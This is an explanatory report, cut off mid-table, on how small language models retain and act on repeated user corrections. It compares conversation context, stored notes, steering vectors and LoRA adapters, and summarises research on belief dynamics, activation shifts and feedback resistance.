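# Steering small neural models through repeated natural-language corrections

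## What is a verbal correction, and which parts of a small model can it change?

A verbal correction is a description, in ordinary language, of what was wrong with a language model's output or how the output should change. Examples include "shorter" and "you swapped cause and effect in the second paragraph". People often correct chatbots this way, but by default the effect ends with the conversation. Researchers have tried to make it last by saving corrections as text, converting them into changes to the model's internal signals, or training them into the model.

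A language model is a neural network, in effect one long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. "Small" has no agreed cut-off. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes fitting a language model into a mobile word game, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters. Much of the research on corrections uses somewhat larger models, so from here on "small model" means one with roughly 0.5 to 12 billion parameters.

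Suppose a physics student runs an assistant with 8 billion parameters on her laptop. She asks why a pendulum's period does not depend on its mass, gets six paragraphs and a table, and types "shorter". Later, on other subjects, she types "no tables" and "show the derivation". Over a month she sends these three messages dozens of times. They resemble the examples of ordinary user feedback that Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) give in *UPSHIFT*, and one of the two models they test is Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The student never writes down a general rule. Wang and colleagues point out that users often just react to the answer in front of them, which leaves the rule to be inferred. Two of her corrections also conflict, since a derivation makes an answer longer. Any method that stores "shorter" only as a preference for fewer words will work against "show the derivation".

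Corrections differ in how much information they give the model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model write test corrections at three levels: how to fix the fault, what the fault is, or only that the answer is wrong. For the student these would be "cut it to one paragraph", "this is too long" and "no, not like that". They also collected feedback from real chat logs and had a model judge whether each piece should apply to every future user with the same question. The model judged that 47.9 percent should, and a human checker agreed with 86.1 percent of the judgments in a sample. Their example of a correction that should not apply to everyone is a user asking for a pasta recipe and then wanting it vegan. The student's three corrections are also personal, so a change that suits her should not reach other people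 who use the same model.

### Weights, context and activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Its weights, which this report also calls parameters, are the numbers set by training. They determine how the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so the student's assistant has the same 8 billion weights after her fortieth "shorter" as before the first.

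The context is everything the model reads before it answers: any standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new question. While processing that text, the model computes another set of numbers, called activations, which are specific to that text and are not used in the next conversation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute their activations in a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers fit together. Each token has a running vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. A layer takes the vector *x*, computes a function *f(x)*, and adds the result back, so that *x* becomes *x + f(x)*. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. One type of layer, attention,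 moves information from one token's stream to another's, so the word "shorter" can influence tokens the model writes several paragraphs later. Because layers update the stream by addition, outside software can also add a vector, which the later layers process along with the rest.

Researchers use the term in-context learning when text in the context changes what a model does without changing its weights. The standard example is a prompt with a few worked examples of a new task, but *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) also includes plain instructions. A correction in the middle of a chat works the same way. The paper also notes that the context has a limited length and that small differences in wording or order can change the result.

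### Four places to keep a correction

By default, a correction stays in the conversation's context, where attention can draw on it for each new question. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) calls this storage exact, but the information is lost when the session ends unless software finds it and inserts it again. Without that step, the model gives the student tables again when she opens a new chat.

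A stored note preserves a correction after the chat ends. The student, or a program acting for her, saves "short answers, no tables, always show the derivation" and puts the line at the start of every session. Editing the assistant's standing prompt has the same effect. Both methods still depend on in-context learning. Somebody also has to write a good note, and Wang and colleagues warn that a written summary may capture only part of what a user keeps asking for.

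A steering vector stores the correction as a list of numbers, which software adds to the residual stream during generation. An activation *h* becomes *h + αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* sets the strength. UPSHIFT obtains *v* by averaging the difference in activations between a user's uncorrected and corrected replies. The new context then doesn't need to mention tables or length.

The remaining part a correction can change is the weights. One way to do this is self-distillation, which *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) describes as training a model that sees only the question to match its own output when it also sees the feedback. Retraining all 8 billion weights for one user's preference about tables would be excessive. An adapter avoids this because it is a small addition to the weights that is trained while the original weights stay frozen.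 The best-known type is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

LoRA works on one weight matrix at a time. For an input *x*, a model with original matrix *W₀* computes *W₀x*. With the adapter, it computes *W₀x + BAx*, where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices. Training changes only *A* and *B*. If *W₀* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, *A* reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8 and *B* expands those 8 back to 4,096. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

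The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an adapter's size as the rank times the sum of the input and output widths. At rank 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the matrix. A real model has many such matrices, and an adapter may cover a good number of them. In one set-up for the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then took about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, whereas separate full copies would have needed 35 terabytes. Many users can therefore share one base model and each keep a private adapter for their personal corrections.

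A steering vector is even smaller than the adapter above. In a model whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, a vector for one layer has 4,096 entries, a sixteenth as many as the adapter. It can also do less, because a plain vector adds the same thing at every token. The adapter adds *BAx*, which depends on *x*, so it could in principle shorten the student's essays and leave her proofs at full length.

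Ostermann and colleagues use published results to rate prompting, adapters and steering on eight criteria, and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". The table follows their ratings for cost and reversibility, and lists live conversations and stored notes separately.

| Place | How long the effect lasts | Cost | How to undo it | Inputs it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Until the session ends or the text drops out of the context | No training; the correction takes up context | Start a new session | Later replies in the same conversation |
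| Stored note or edited prompt | Until someone changes the note | No training; the note takes up context in every session | Delete the line | Every session that includes the note |
| Steering vector | As long as software keeps adding it | Some example replies to compute it, then one addition per token at each steered layer | Set the strength to zero | Every token that receives it, unless a condition switches it off |
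| Adapter on the weights | As long as the adapter stays attached | Usually a training run, with data and tuning | Detach the adapter or subtract *BA* | Potentially every input |

Full retraining is the only option that is hard to reverse, because it overwrites the original weights, which can be restored only from a saved copy.

The last column needs more caution than the others. Ostermann and colleagues rate simple steering as well targeted, partly because in earlier work it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, by only 2 to 4 percent. Jumle applied a stricter measure to models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, counting how many replies to unrelated prompts stayed identical, token for token. About 98 percent did when software added the stored vector only in conversations that resembled the original one, compared with 6 to 10 percent when the vector was always on.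 Both results can be true because a model can keep its exam score and still reword nearly everything it writes. For example, an always-on "no tables" vector would also be active when the student asks for a shopping list.

Prompting and steering also differ in what they can express. *Memory Inception* (2026) describes prompting as flexible but prone to fade over time, and steering as compact but rigid, with little room for multi-part instructions. For example, a note can easily hold "Keep the prose short but show every step", but it is much less clear that one direction in the activations can.

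### Feedback at inference and feedback in training

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of language feedback and sorts it by when it takes effect. Language can define the task before any attempt begins, by describing the goal and what counts as success, which the survey calls a grounding signal. It can also act at inference, while the model is in use, which the survey calls deliberative feedback. For example, pointing out that the third step of a calculation divides by the wrong number redirects that one attempt but leaves the model unchanged. Finally, language can act as a learning signal in training, where it alters the weights and therefore all later interactions.

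The same correction can be deliberative feedback or a learning signal. When the student types "shorter", it is deliberative feedback. It becomes a learning signal if her software collects a month of chats and trains an adapter on them. Some of the correction's meaning may be lost in training, because methods differ in how much of the wording they keep. Tayal and colleagues arrange these methods by compression, from those that train on the whole critique to those that reduce it to a single preference between two replies. If "no tables" is reduced to a preference for the second reply over the first, the training data contain no direct evidence of whether the table, the length or the tone was at fault.

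Stored notes fit this scheme as an extension of deliberative feedback, because memory can carry that feedback past a single episode. Steering vectors don't fit, because they act at inference without changing the weights but can persist between sessions without any text. Timing is therefore too coarse to show what a correction changes. For small models, it is more useful to classify corrections by whether they change text, activations or weights.

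### Why small models matter, and why they are the hard case

Small models run on hardware that people own. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists two versions, E2B and E4B, that work offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Somewhat larger models run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with its weights rounded to 4 bits needed about 7.5 gigabytes of memory and produced 7.3 tokens a second, roughly the pace of silent reading.

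Running a model locally helps protect privacy, which is especially important for corrections because a long record of them also describes the person who made them. *lm-Meter* (2025) argues that keeping both the model and the data on the device avoids the exposure of sending health, financial or company information to a cloud service. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to an assistant that adapts to its user on the device by steering from simple feedback, without retraining or server updates. In a 34-person study, participants reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted over several sessions.

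Running a model locally also gives the user access to its internals. Someone who uses a model through a company's website can correct it in conversation and perhaps edit a saved note, but normally cannot change its activations. With an open model, the user can make corrections in all four places. Google released the raw weights of Gemma 4 alongside compressed versions, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes the models as sized for both use and fine-tuning on hardware ranging from Android devices to workstations.

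Most of these methods depend on the model understanding the correction. This is obvious for a conversation or a note, but it is equally true of UPSHIFT, which extracts its vector from the model's own corrected replies, and of self-distillation, which uses such replies as the training target. If the assistant keeps producing tables after "no tables", the difference between the replies before and after the correction contains nothing about tables, so neither method has anything useful to store.

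In-context learning tends to get weaker as models shrink, and so do the gains from self-distillation, which trains a model on its own guided answers. The experiments in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) guided the model with worked demonstrations instead of user corrections, but both rely on in-context learning. On a science question-answering task, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with a 7-billion one and seven points with a 14-billion one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern against GRPO, a standard method that trains on scores alone. Self-distillation did better than GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and worse on the 1.5-billion version. Yet it gained slightly on Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model less than half that size, so parameter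 count is only a rough guide to whether a model can use a correction.

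## What happens inside a model when it reads a correction?

When the physics student types "no tables", the assistant's activations change but its weights do not. Researchers explain the effect of that change in different ways, and the account with the most exact predictions treats the text as evidence (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*).

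### Context as evidence

A model can continue a text in many ways, and what it has read makes some of them more likely. Bigelow and colleagues use "concept" to mean a pattern that the text might follow, and "belief" to mean the probability that the model in effect assigns to that pattern. A belief in this sense is only a number that predicts the model's answers.

One of their tasks shows how this works. The model reads sentences about finance, each with a sentiment label, but the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" have traded places. Call the swapped scheme *c* and the usual scheme *c′*. Bayes' rule gives the odds of one against the other after the model has read a text *x*:

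*p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]*

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning how the model leans before it sees any examples. The second measures how much better *c* explains the text than *c′* does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds equal the starting belief, *b*, plus the evidence. Log odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative log odds mean the usual labels are more likely. In this task *b* is negative because nearly everything the model saw in training used the labels normally.

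The next part is the evidence from *N* examples, each of which fits the swapped scheme and contradicts the usual one. Earlier studies found that later examples add less, with the gains shrinking as a power of *N*, so Bigelow and colleagues take a total that would otherwise grow in proportion to *N* and multiply it by *N^(−α)*. The result is *γN^(1−α)*, where the constant *γ* sets how strong the evidence is and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. Every example counts equally when *α* = 0, but at *α* = 0.5 the evidence grows with the square root of *N*, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

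Steering adds the last term. Here Bigelow and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activations. If so, the log odds depend on how far an activation extends in that direction. Adding *m* copies of a steering vector then shifts them by *a·m*, whatever the text. (The strength *m* does the job of *α* in the earlier steering formula *h + αv*.) The constant *a* measures how much one unit of steering moves the log odds. Since the shift does not depend on the text, it works like a change to the starting belief. The full formula is:

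*log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)*

Log odds *L* correspond to a probability of *1 / (1 + e^(−L))*. This S-shaped curve is steep around zero and nearly flat when *L* is very negative or very positive. Behaviour flips where the log odds cross zero, at *N\* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))*.

In an invented example with *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the flip without steering comes when the square root of *N* reaches 4, at 16 examples. Steering with *a·m* = 2 lowers the required square root to 2, so the flip comes at 4 examples. The last column of the table triples both *b* and *γ*.

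| Examples | Chance of the new behaviour | With steering, *a·m* = 2 | No steering, *b* = −12, *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 25 | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

In the second column, the first example raises the log odds by one unit, from −4 to −3, but raises the chance by only 3 points. Going from 9 to 16 examples also raises the log odds by one unit, but raises the chance by 23 points. The last column has the same flip point but a much more sudden change. The chance has barely risen after nine examples and is close to 100% after 25. How abrupt the flip looks therefore depends on the strength of both the initial resistance and the evidence. If corrections work like these examples, the student's first few could move the log odds without changing anything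 she can see.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and also on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Most tasks used personas, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. The researchers showed the model up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers matched the persona, then asked it, yes or no, whether a new statement was something it would say. They tested 25 different numbers of examples, with 100 random sequences for each, at many steering strengths. For each model and task, they fitted four numbers (*a*, *b*, *γ* and *α*) to 725 averages.

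Averaged over five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also predicted where the flip would come, with correlations of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 for the same three models. On the relabelled sentiment task, which needed many more examples than the personas did, the correlation was 0.96. It dropped to 0.87 for traits the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science or music.

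These are strong results for a formula with four parameters, but the test was easier than it may sound because the held-out steering strengths were between or beside the ones used for fitting, and every number of examples tested also appeared in the fitting data. The formula also describes averages over 100 sequences better than single sequences, so the student's single conversation could be much more erratic than the curve.

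Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. Bigelow and colleagues could not tell whether the model encodes the concepts in a non-linear way, their steering vectors were poor, or the model lacks the concepts. In the models where moderate steering worked, very strong steering broke the pattern and moved the answers towards an even split between yes and no, even after a long run of examples. In Llama, the formula held for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 on the "life has no meaning" persona, and for a wider range on some others. A check on Llama-3.1-70B again gave a correlation of 0.98, but this larger model adopted the personas after only a few examples, while the small models often needed more.

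Two later papers use the formula and describe its limits. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies it to models learning the structure of a graph from context, to test whether they infer the structure or just copy recent tokens. It proposes that *b* falls as a rule gets more complex, so that complicated rules need more evidence. If so, "no tables" should be easier to establish than "no tables unless I ask for a comparison". *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes a model's current answer from the weight of evidence behind it, because two models can give the same answer but need different amounts of contrary evidence to change it. It also notes that the formula covers steering that stays on while the model reads the evidence, but not a one-time change to the activations.

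### From examples to corrections

These experiments used question-and-answer examples and never told the model that it had made a mistake, so applying the formula to a correction such as "no tables" is an inference. There is some reason to doubt that the formula carries over unchanged. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared demonstrations of a task, such as pairs of countries and capitals, with written instructions for the same task. The two produced different internal representations and activated mechanisms that overlap only in part, which may be why giving a model both often works better than giving it one.

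Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on verbal corrections in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*. They had six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters complete a sentence, then asked each model up to four times to revise its text to be "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". To measure the shift in activations that accompanied each request, they averaged the activations over the new reply and subtracted the average for the previous one.

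The shift in activations pointed partly in the same direction as a steering vector built separately from toxic and non-toxic texts. The shift from a request to be more concise aligned less with that vector, and random directions barely aligned with it at all. The researchers then added the average shift to the activations in new conversations with no request to revise. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the written request had. So at least one kind of verbal correction acts on a small model partly by moving its activations along a direction that steering can also use.

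Almost all of the improvement came from the first request. In Qwen2.5-3B the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.650 to 0.244 after one request and to 0.218 after four, so the first request accounted for 94 percent of the total drop. In the formula, the first request would be worth many examples and the repeats very little. That makes sense if repeating a general instruction gives the model almost no new information, whereas each example in the persona tests was different. Wording also mattered. When the researchers dropped a second sentence that explicitly banned hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, the score after one request was 0.351 instead of 0.244. But these were scripted requests for a general quality, not responses to a particular error. The next section covers how much small models take up from more specific corrections.

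What a model writes after reading a correction also affects whether it changes its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small models multiple-choice questions and then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee recorded the activations at the end of that message, before the model began its reply, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the model would change its answer. The classifier was trained on questions the model had first got wrong and tested on questions it had first got right. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, the classifier did better than chance, which is consistent with a single tendency to give way behind both good and bad changes of mind. With 1,024 tokens, it did no better than chance. The activations were the same in both cases, so the difference arose while the model was writing its reply. A formula that predicts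 an immediate yes or no doesn't account for that reply, which becomes part of the context.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) describe the same process in terms of weights. In *Learning without training*, they proved that a transformer layer that reads extra text gives exactly the same output as a layer with slightly different weights that never read it.

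The proof follows one token through a layer. Attention first gathers information from the rest of the text and produces a vector, which a weight matrix *W* then multiplies. Let *a* be attention's output without the correction (a vector here, unrelated to the steering constant) and *a + δ* its output with the correction. The layer then computes *W(a + δ)*. To get the same result from *a* alone, add this matrix to *W*:

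*ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²*

Multiplying *ΔW* by *a* gives *Wδ*, because *aᵀa* equals *‖a‖²* and cancels. So *(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)*, which is what the layer computed with the correction in the context. *ΔW* has rank 1, the same as the smallest possible LoRA adapter. In a full transformer, where each layer adds its result to the residual stream, an exact match also requires adding a vector, much as steering does. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to layers like those in Google's Gemma models.

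The model's weights stay fixed while it reads. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never calculates *ΔW* and that the result is only a mathematical equivalence. Once the correction leaves the context, *δ* is zero and so is *ΔW*.

The result also shows why a correction is hard to store exactly. *ΔW* depends on *a*, which differs from token to token. Suppose *W* leaves vectors unchanged, *a* is (1, 0) and the correction adds (0, 1). Adding the matching *ΔW* to *W* turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) but leaves a token whose vector is (0, 1) unchanged, even if the correction would have changed that token too. In general, no fixed change to the weights can reproduce the correction for every token, so a fixed change can at best be a compromise. Dherin and colleagues found one by fitting a single patch to as many as 100 inputs. As they used more inputs, the patch came closer to the effect of the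 real context on new ones.

They ran that test on a one-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, so it is weak evidence about language models. They also showed that the successive changes can be written as gradient descent, the usual method of training, but they acknowledge that this is partly algebra, since any series of additions can be written that way. Ordinary training on the same examples gave similar changes, which is better evidence, though again only in small transformers fitting straight-line relationships. The belief formula makes testable predictions about behaviour, but the weight account is true of any text, including a correction that the model ignores, so the student can't use it to predict whether "no tables" will work.

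### How a conversation moves the activations

Neither account covers long conversations in much detail, where a correction may arrive after many turns that favor the opposite behavior. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed written conversations to the model and checked the direction again at each turn. Their main model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, is larger than the small models considered here.

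In one conversation, the model's turns made increasingly grand claims about chakras, which some spiritual traditions describe as energy centres in the body. By the end, the direction had reversed for questions on that topic, so false answers fell on the "true" side. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78 percent to zero. For general science questions, the direction hardly changed, and accuracy fell from 99 to 95 percent.

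The researchers then added an exchange close to a correction, in which the user asks the model to review the conversation and report anything problematic, and the model's scripted reply criticises its earlier answers. This moved the activations much of the way back. It also unexpectedly made the separation of true from false slightly worse for general questions, although accuracy on them stayed at about 95 percent. Because the exchange included the scripted self-criticism, the test can't show the effect of the user's message alone.

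Lampinen and colleagues doubt that "belief" is the right word for what changes, and think it more likely that the model is adopting the role the conversation gives it. When the model read a script in which two AI systems argue over whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. If the model is adopting roles, a correction works partly by giving it a new one, such as critic of its own answers.

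The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker shifts, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from the smaller model's weaker grasp of the context. A small model might therefore drift less over a long chat, but if that is because it uses context poorly, corrections may also have less effect on it.

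One of their results conflicts with the belief formula. They built a vector that pushed the model towards "yes" when the context was empty, but the same vector pushed it towards "no" after the chakras conversation. In the formula, *a* is a fixed number for each model and task, but to explain this result it would have to change sign partway through a chat. The reversal did not happen in a conversation about consciousness, so it is not general. But the formula fit well on contexts made of uniform examples, which are much tidier than a month of messages from the student.

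### Internal states that no prompt produces

The belief formula treats steering and text as two ways of moving the same quantity. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, accept this as a useful abstraction but argue that steering and text are not equivalent inside the model. They prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the activations that steering creates. The map from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in its target space.

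A model with a limited context can process only a finite number of different prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite set of activations in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation away from its point in that set, and the new activation is extremely unlikely to match another point in the set exactly.

Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation from one prompt and a natural activation from another as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a very smooth kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is positive, so the two activations almost surely differ. The theorem covers steering vectors computed in the usual way, as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Even a vector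 designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

The proof assumes that the weights started from an ordinary random distribution and went through a finite number of training steps, that the model's internal functions are smooth, and that the two sets of prompts vary in length and wording. These conditions are mild, but a bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns exact matches in exact arithmetic. Even a nudge too small to affect a single word would move the activations to a point no prompt reaches, so the theorem alone doesn't show that steering does anything strange. The theorem also doesn't cover models with rounded weights, the form in which many people run small models at home.

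Mishra and colleagues tested three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using a search method that recovers a prompt from its activations. The method worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. They also gave the models up to 64 examples of the behaviour that steering produced. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 32 or more examples began to produce similar behaviour, but the activations moved further from the steered ones. A version of that model with weights rounded to 4 bits gave no close matches either.

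These findings are compatible with the belief formula's good fit, because the formula predicts answers, not the activations behind them. They are also compatible with the partial alignment Lee and colleagues measured, because two shifts can point in roughly the same direction and still end far apart. In one test, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model copied a steered reply word for word when told to, but its activations still did not match those behind the steered reply. If the student replaced her "no tables" note with a steering vector, the tables might still disappear, but she could not assume that the vector would affect the answers to her other questions as the note did.

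## How much of a correction does a small model take up, and does repeating it help?

A model can receive a correction that spells out the fix and still leave the mistake in. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a small model (Qwen3-8B) and a larger one (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) revise faulty answers with and without a user's correction.

One test used planted errors, so the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. They took 500 hard questions, many of them about programming, mathematics or logic, along with answers from o3, an OpenAI model. Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four ways, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. The first version swapped a cause and its effect, for example by saying that higher interest rates led to inflation instead of the reverse. The second left out a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command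 from erasing every account. The third replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, and the fourth reversed a piece of logic, for example by changing "true" to "false". Gemini also wrote a short, casual message telling the model how to fix each error.

A separate test used 1,000 real complaints from chat logs. In both tests, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the revision had dealt with the problem.

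| Model and test | Fixed without the correction | Fixed with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |

In a more detailed breakdown in the same paper, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2 to 80.8 percent on the planted errors, so its gain was about 32 to 35 points. After a message that stated the fix, it still left about a fifth of the errors uncorrected and did worse than Gemini 3 Flash did without help.

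The small model gained more points partly because it had more errors left to fix. A fairer measure is the share of the errors each model missed on its own that it fixed once it had the correction. For the planted errors, where the message contained the fix, that share was roughly 61 percent for Qwen3-8B and 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The small model fell much further behind on the real complaints, fixing about 36 percent compared with 63 percent for the large one.

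The figures for real complaints are much less certain. Human raters agreed well with the checking model on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The test also left out complaints based only on personal taste, which most of the physics student's are, so it doesn't measure how well Qwen3-8B would follow hers.

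Models fix much more when the message says more about the error. On a smaller sample of planted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5 percent when the message said only that something was wrong and 65.9 percent when it described the problem but not the fix, compared with 80.8 percent for the full correction and 49.2 percent for none. A larger model doesn't always gain more from corrections. In an early test on about 400 answers, full corrections raised OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 48.5 to 54.7 percent, a much smaller gain than Qwen3-8B made.

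### Automatic judges often prefer the uncorrected answer

Researchers commonly compare two answers by asking another language model which is better. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this, the results often contradicted the repair rates. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, the judge chose the version written without feedback 37.8 percent of the time and the version written with it 27.2 percent, and called the rest ties. On real complaints, it chose the version without feedback more often for both models. It favored the version with feedback only for Qwen3-8B's revisions of planted errors, choosing it 51.2 percent of the time and the version without feedback 34.3 percent.

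A judge could reasonably prefer the version without feedback if both versions had fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases where the version with feedback had fixed it and the other had not. A reliable judge would pick the fixed version nearly every time. For planted errors, the actual judge picked it in 81 percent of Qwen3-8B's cases and 55 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. For real complaints, the figures were 54 and 34 percent, but these depend on the same checker that agreed poorly with people.

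Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model judging revisions tends to overlook errors it could not fix itself. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini picked the fixed version 87.7 percent of the time when it had been able to repair the same error without help, and 72.2 percent of the time when it had needed the correction. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes to tone and formatting, which the judge appeared to reward even when the original error remained.

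This may explain why some earlier work found user feedback too noisy to be useful, since that work also relied on a model to score the revised answers. It is a particular problem when a small model chooses its own training examples. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it picked the fixed version in only 67.6 percent of cases where just one version was fixed, so it would have missed about a third of the corrections that had worked.

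### Ten rounds of feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much repeated feedback improves a model's answers under nearly ideal conditions. A solver model answers a question with a known answer. If it is wrong, it receives feedback and tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them still in the context. The loop ends when the answer is right or after ten rounds.

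The researchers compared three grades of feedback. The simplest is only a statement that the answer is wrong. For the middle grade, the solver gets the correct answer, plus a worked solution if there is one, and critiques its own attempt. For the best grade, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the critique from the same information. Software masks the final answer in the feedback so that the solver can't copy it.

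Better feedback helped a great deal. On AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent with the best feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then every model levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback, after allowing for some of it being faulty. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25 percent below this target on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

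The researchers call this feedback resistance, meaning a failure to act on clear and accurate feedback. They used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds, with and without extended reasoning. Resistance accounted for 63 to 100 percent of these errors, depending on the task, and poor feedback accounted for most of the rest. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of the classifications they checked.

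The failures classified as resistance include two kinds that the classification doesn't separate. Some look like stubbornness, as the name suggests. On multiple-choice questions, a model could in principle reach the right answer by eliminating each option it was told was wrong, but the solvers often went back to one or two options they had already tried. Other failures look more like a lack of ability. When asked to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16, no model got above 20 percent after ten rounds, even though the feedback left the intermediate products visible.

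Jiang and colleagues tested four possible causes and found little support for any of them:

- **Confidence.** The probability a solver gave to its first answer did not predict how much it would improve.
- **Familiarity.** Questions about people and things with more Wikipedia page views, a rough sign of how often they appear in training data, were neither easier nor harder to correct.
- **Complexity.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
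- **Questions that are hard for everyone.** Three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. In five-digit multiplication, only one of the 141 problems that at least one of them got wrong defeated all three.

Making the solver vary its answers helped somewhat. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, did little by itself. The researchers then also had the model generate 25 answers each round and discarded any it had already tried. This raised scores on both multiple-choice and open questions but still left them short of the target. Discarding repeats works only when a program can recognise a repeated answer, which is easy for a number and much harder for an essay.

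All the solvers had far more than 12 billion parameters. The experiment shows that large models plateau too, but it can't show where a small model would level off, or whether confidence and familiarity would matter as little at that size. The loop also stops at the first right answer, so accuracy can never fall. In real use, a person may keep objecting after the model is right, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model would then abandon the right answer.

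### The same loop with small models

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran a very similar loop with three small models as a baseline for its own method. After each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. The table shows the percentage each model had solved of 500 difficult mathematics problems and of 126 GPQA questions, which were given without answer options. The last column shows results for the method described in the next part.

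| Model and test | First answer | After 3 corrections | After 9 corrections | After 9 edits in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.0 | 76.6 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
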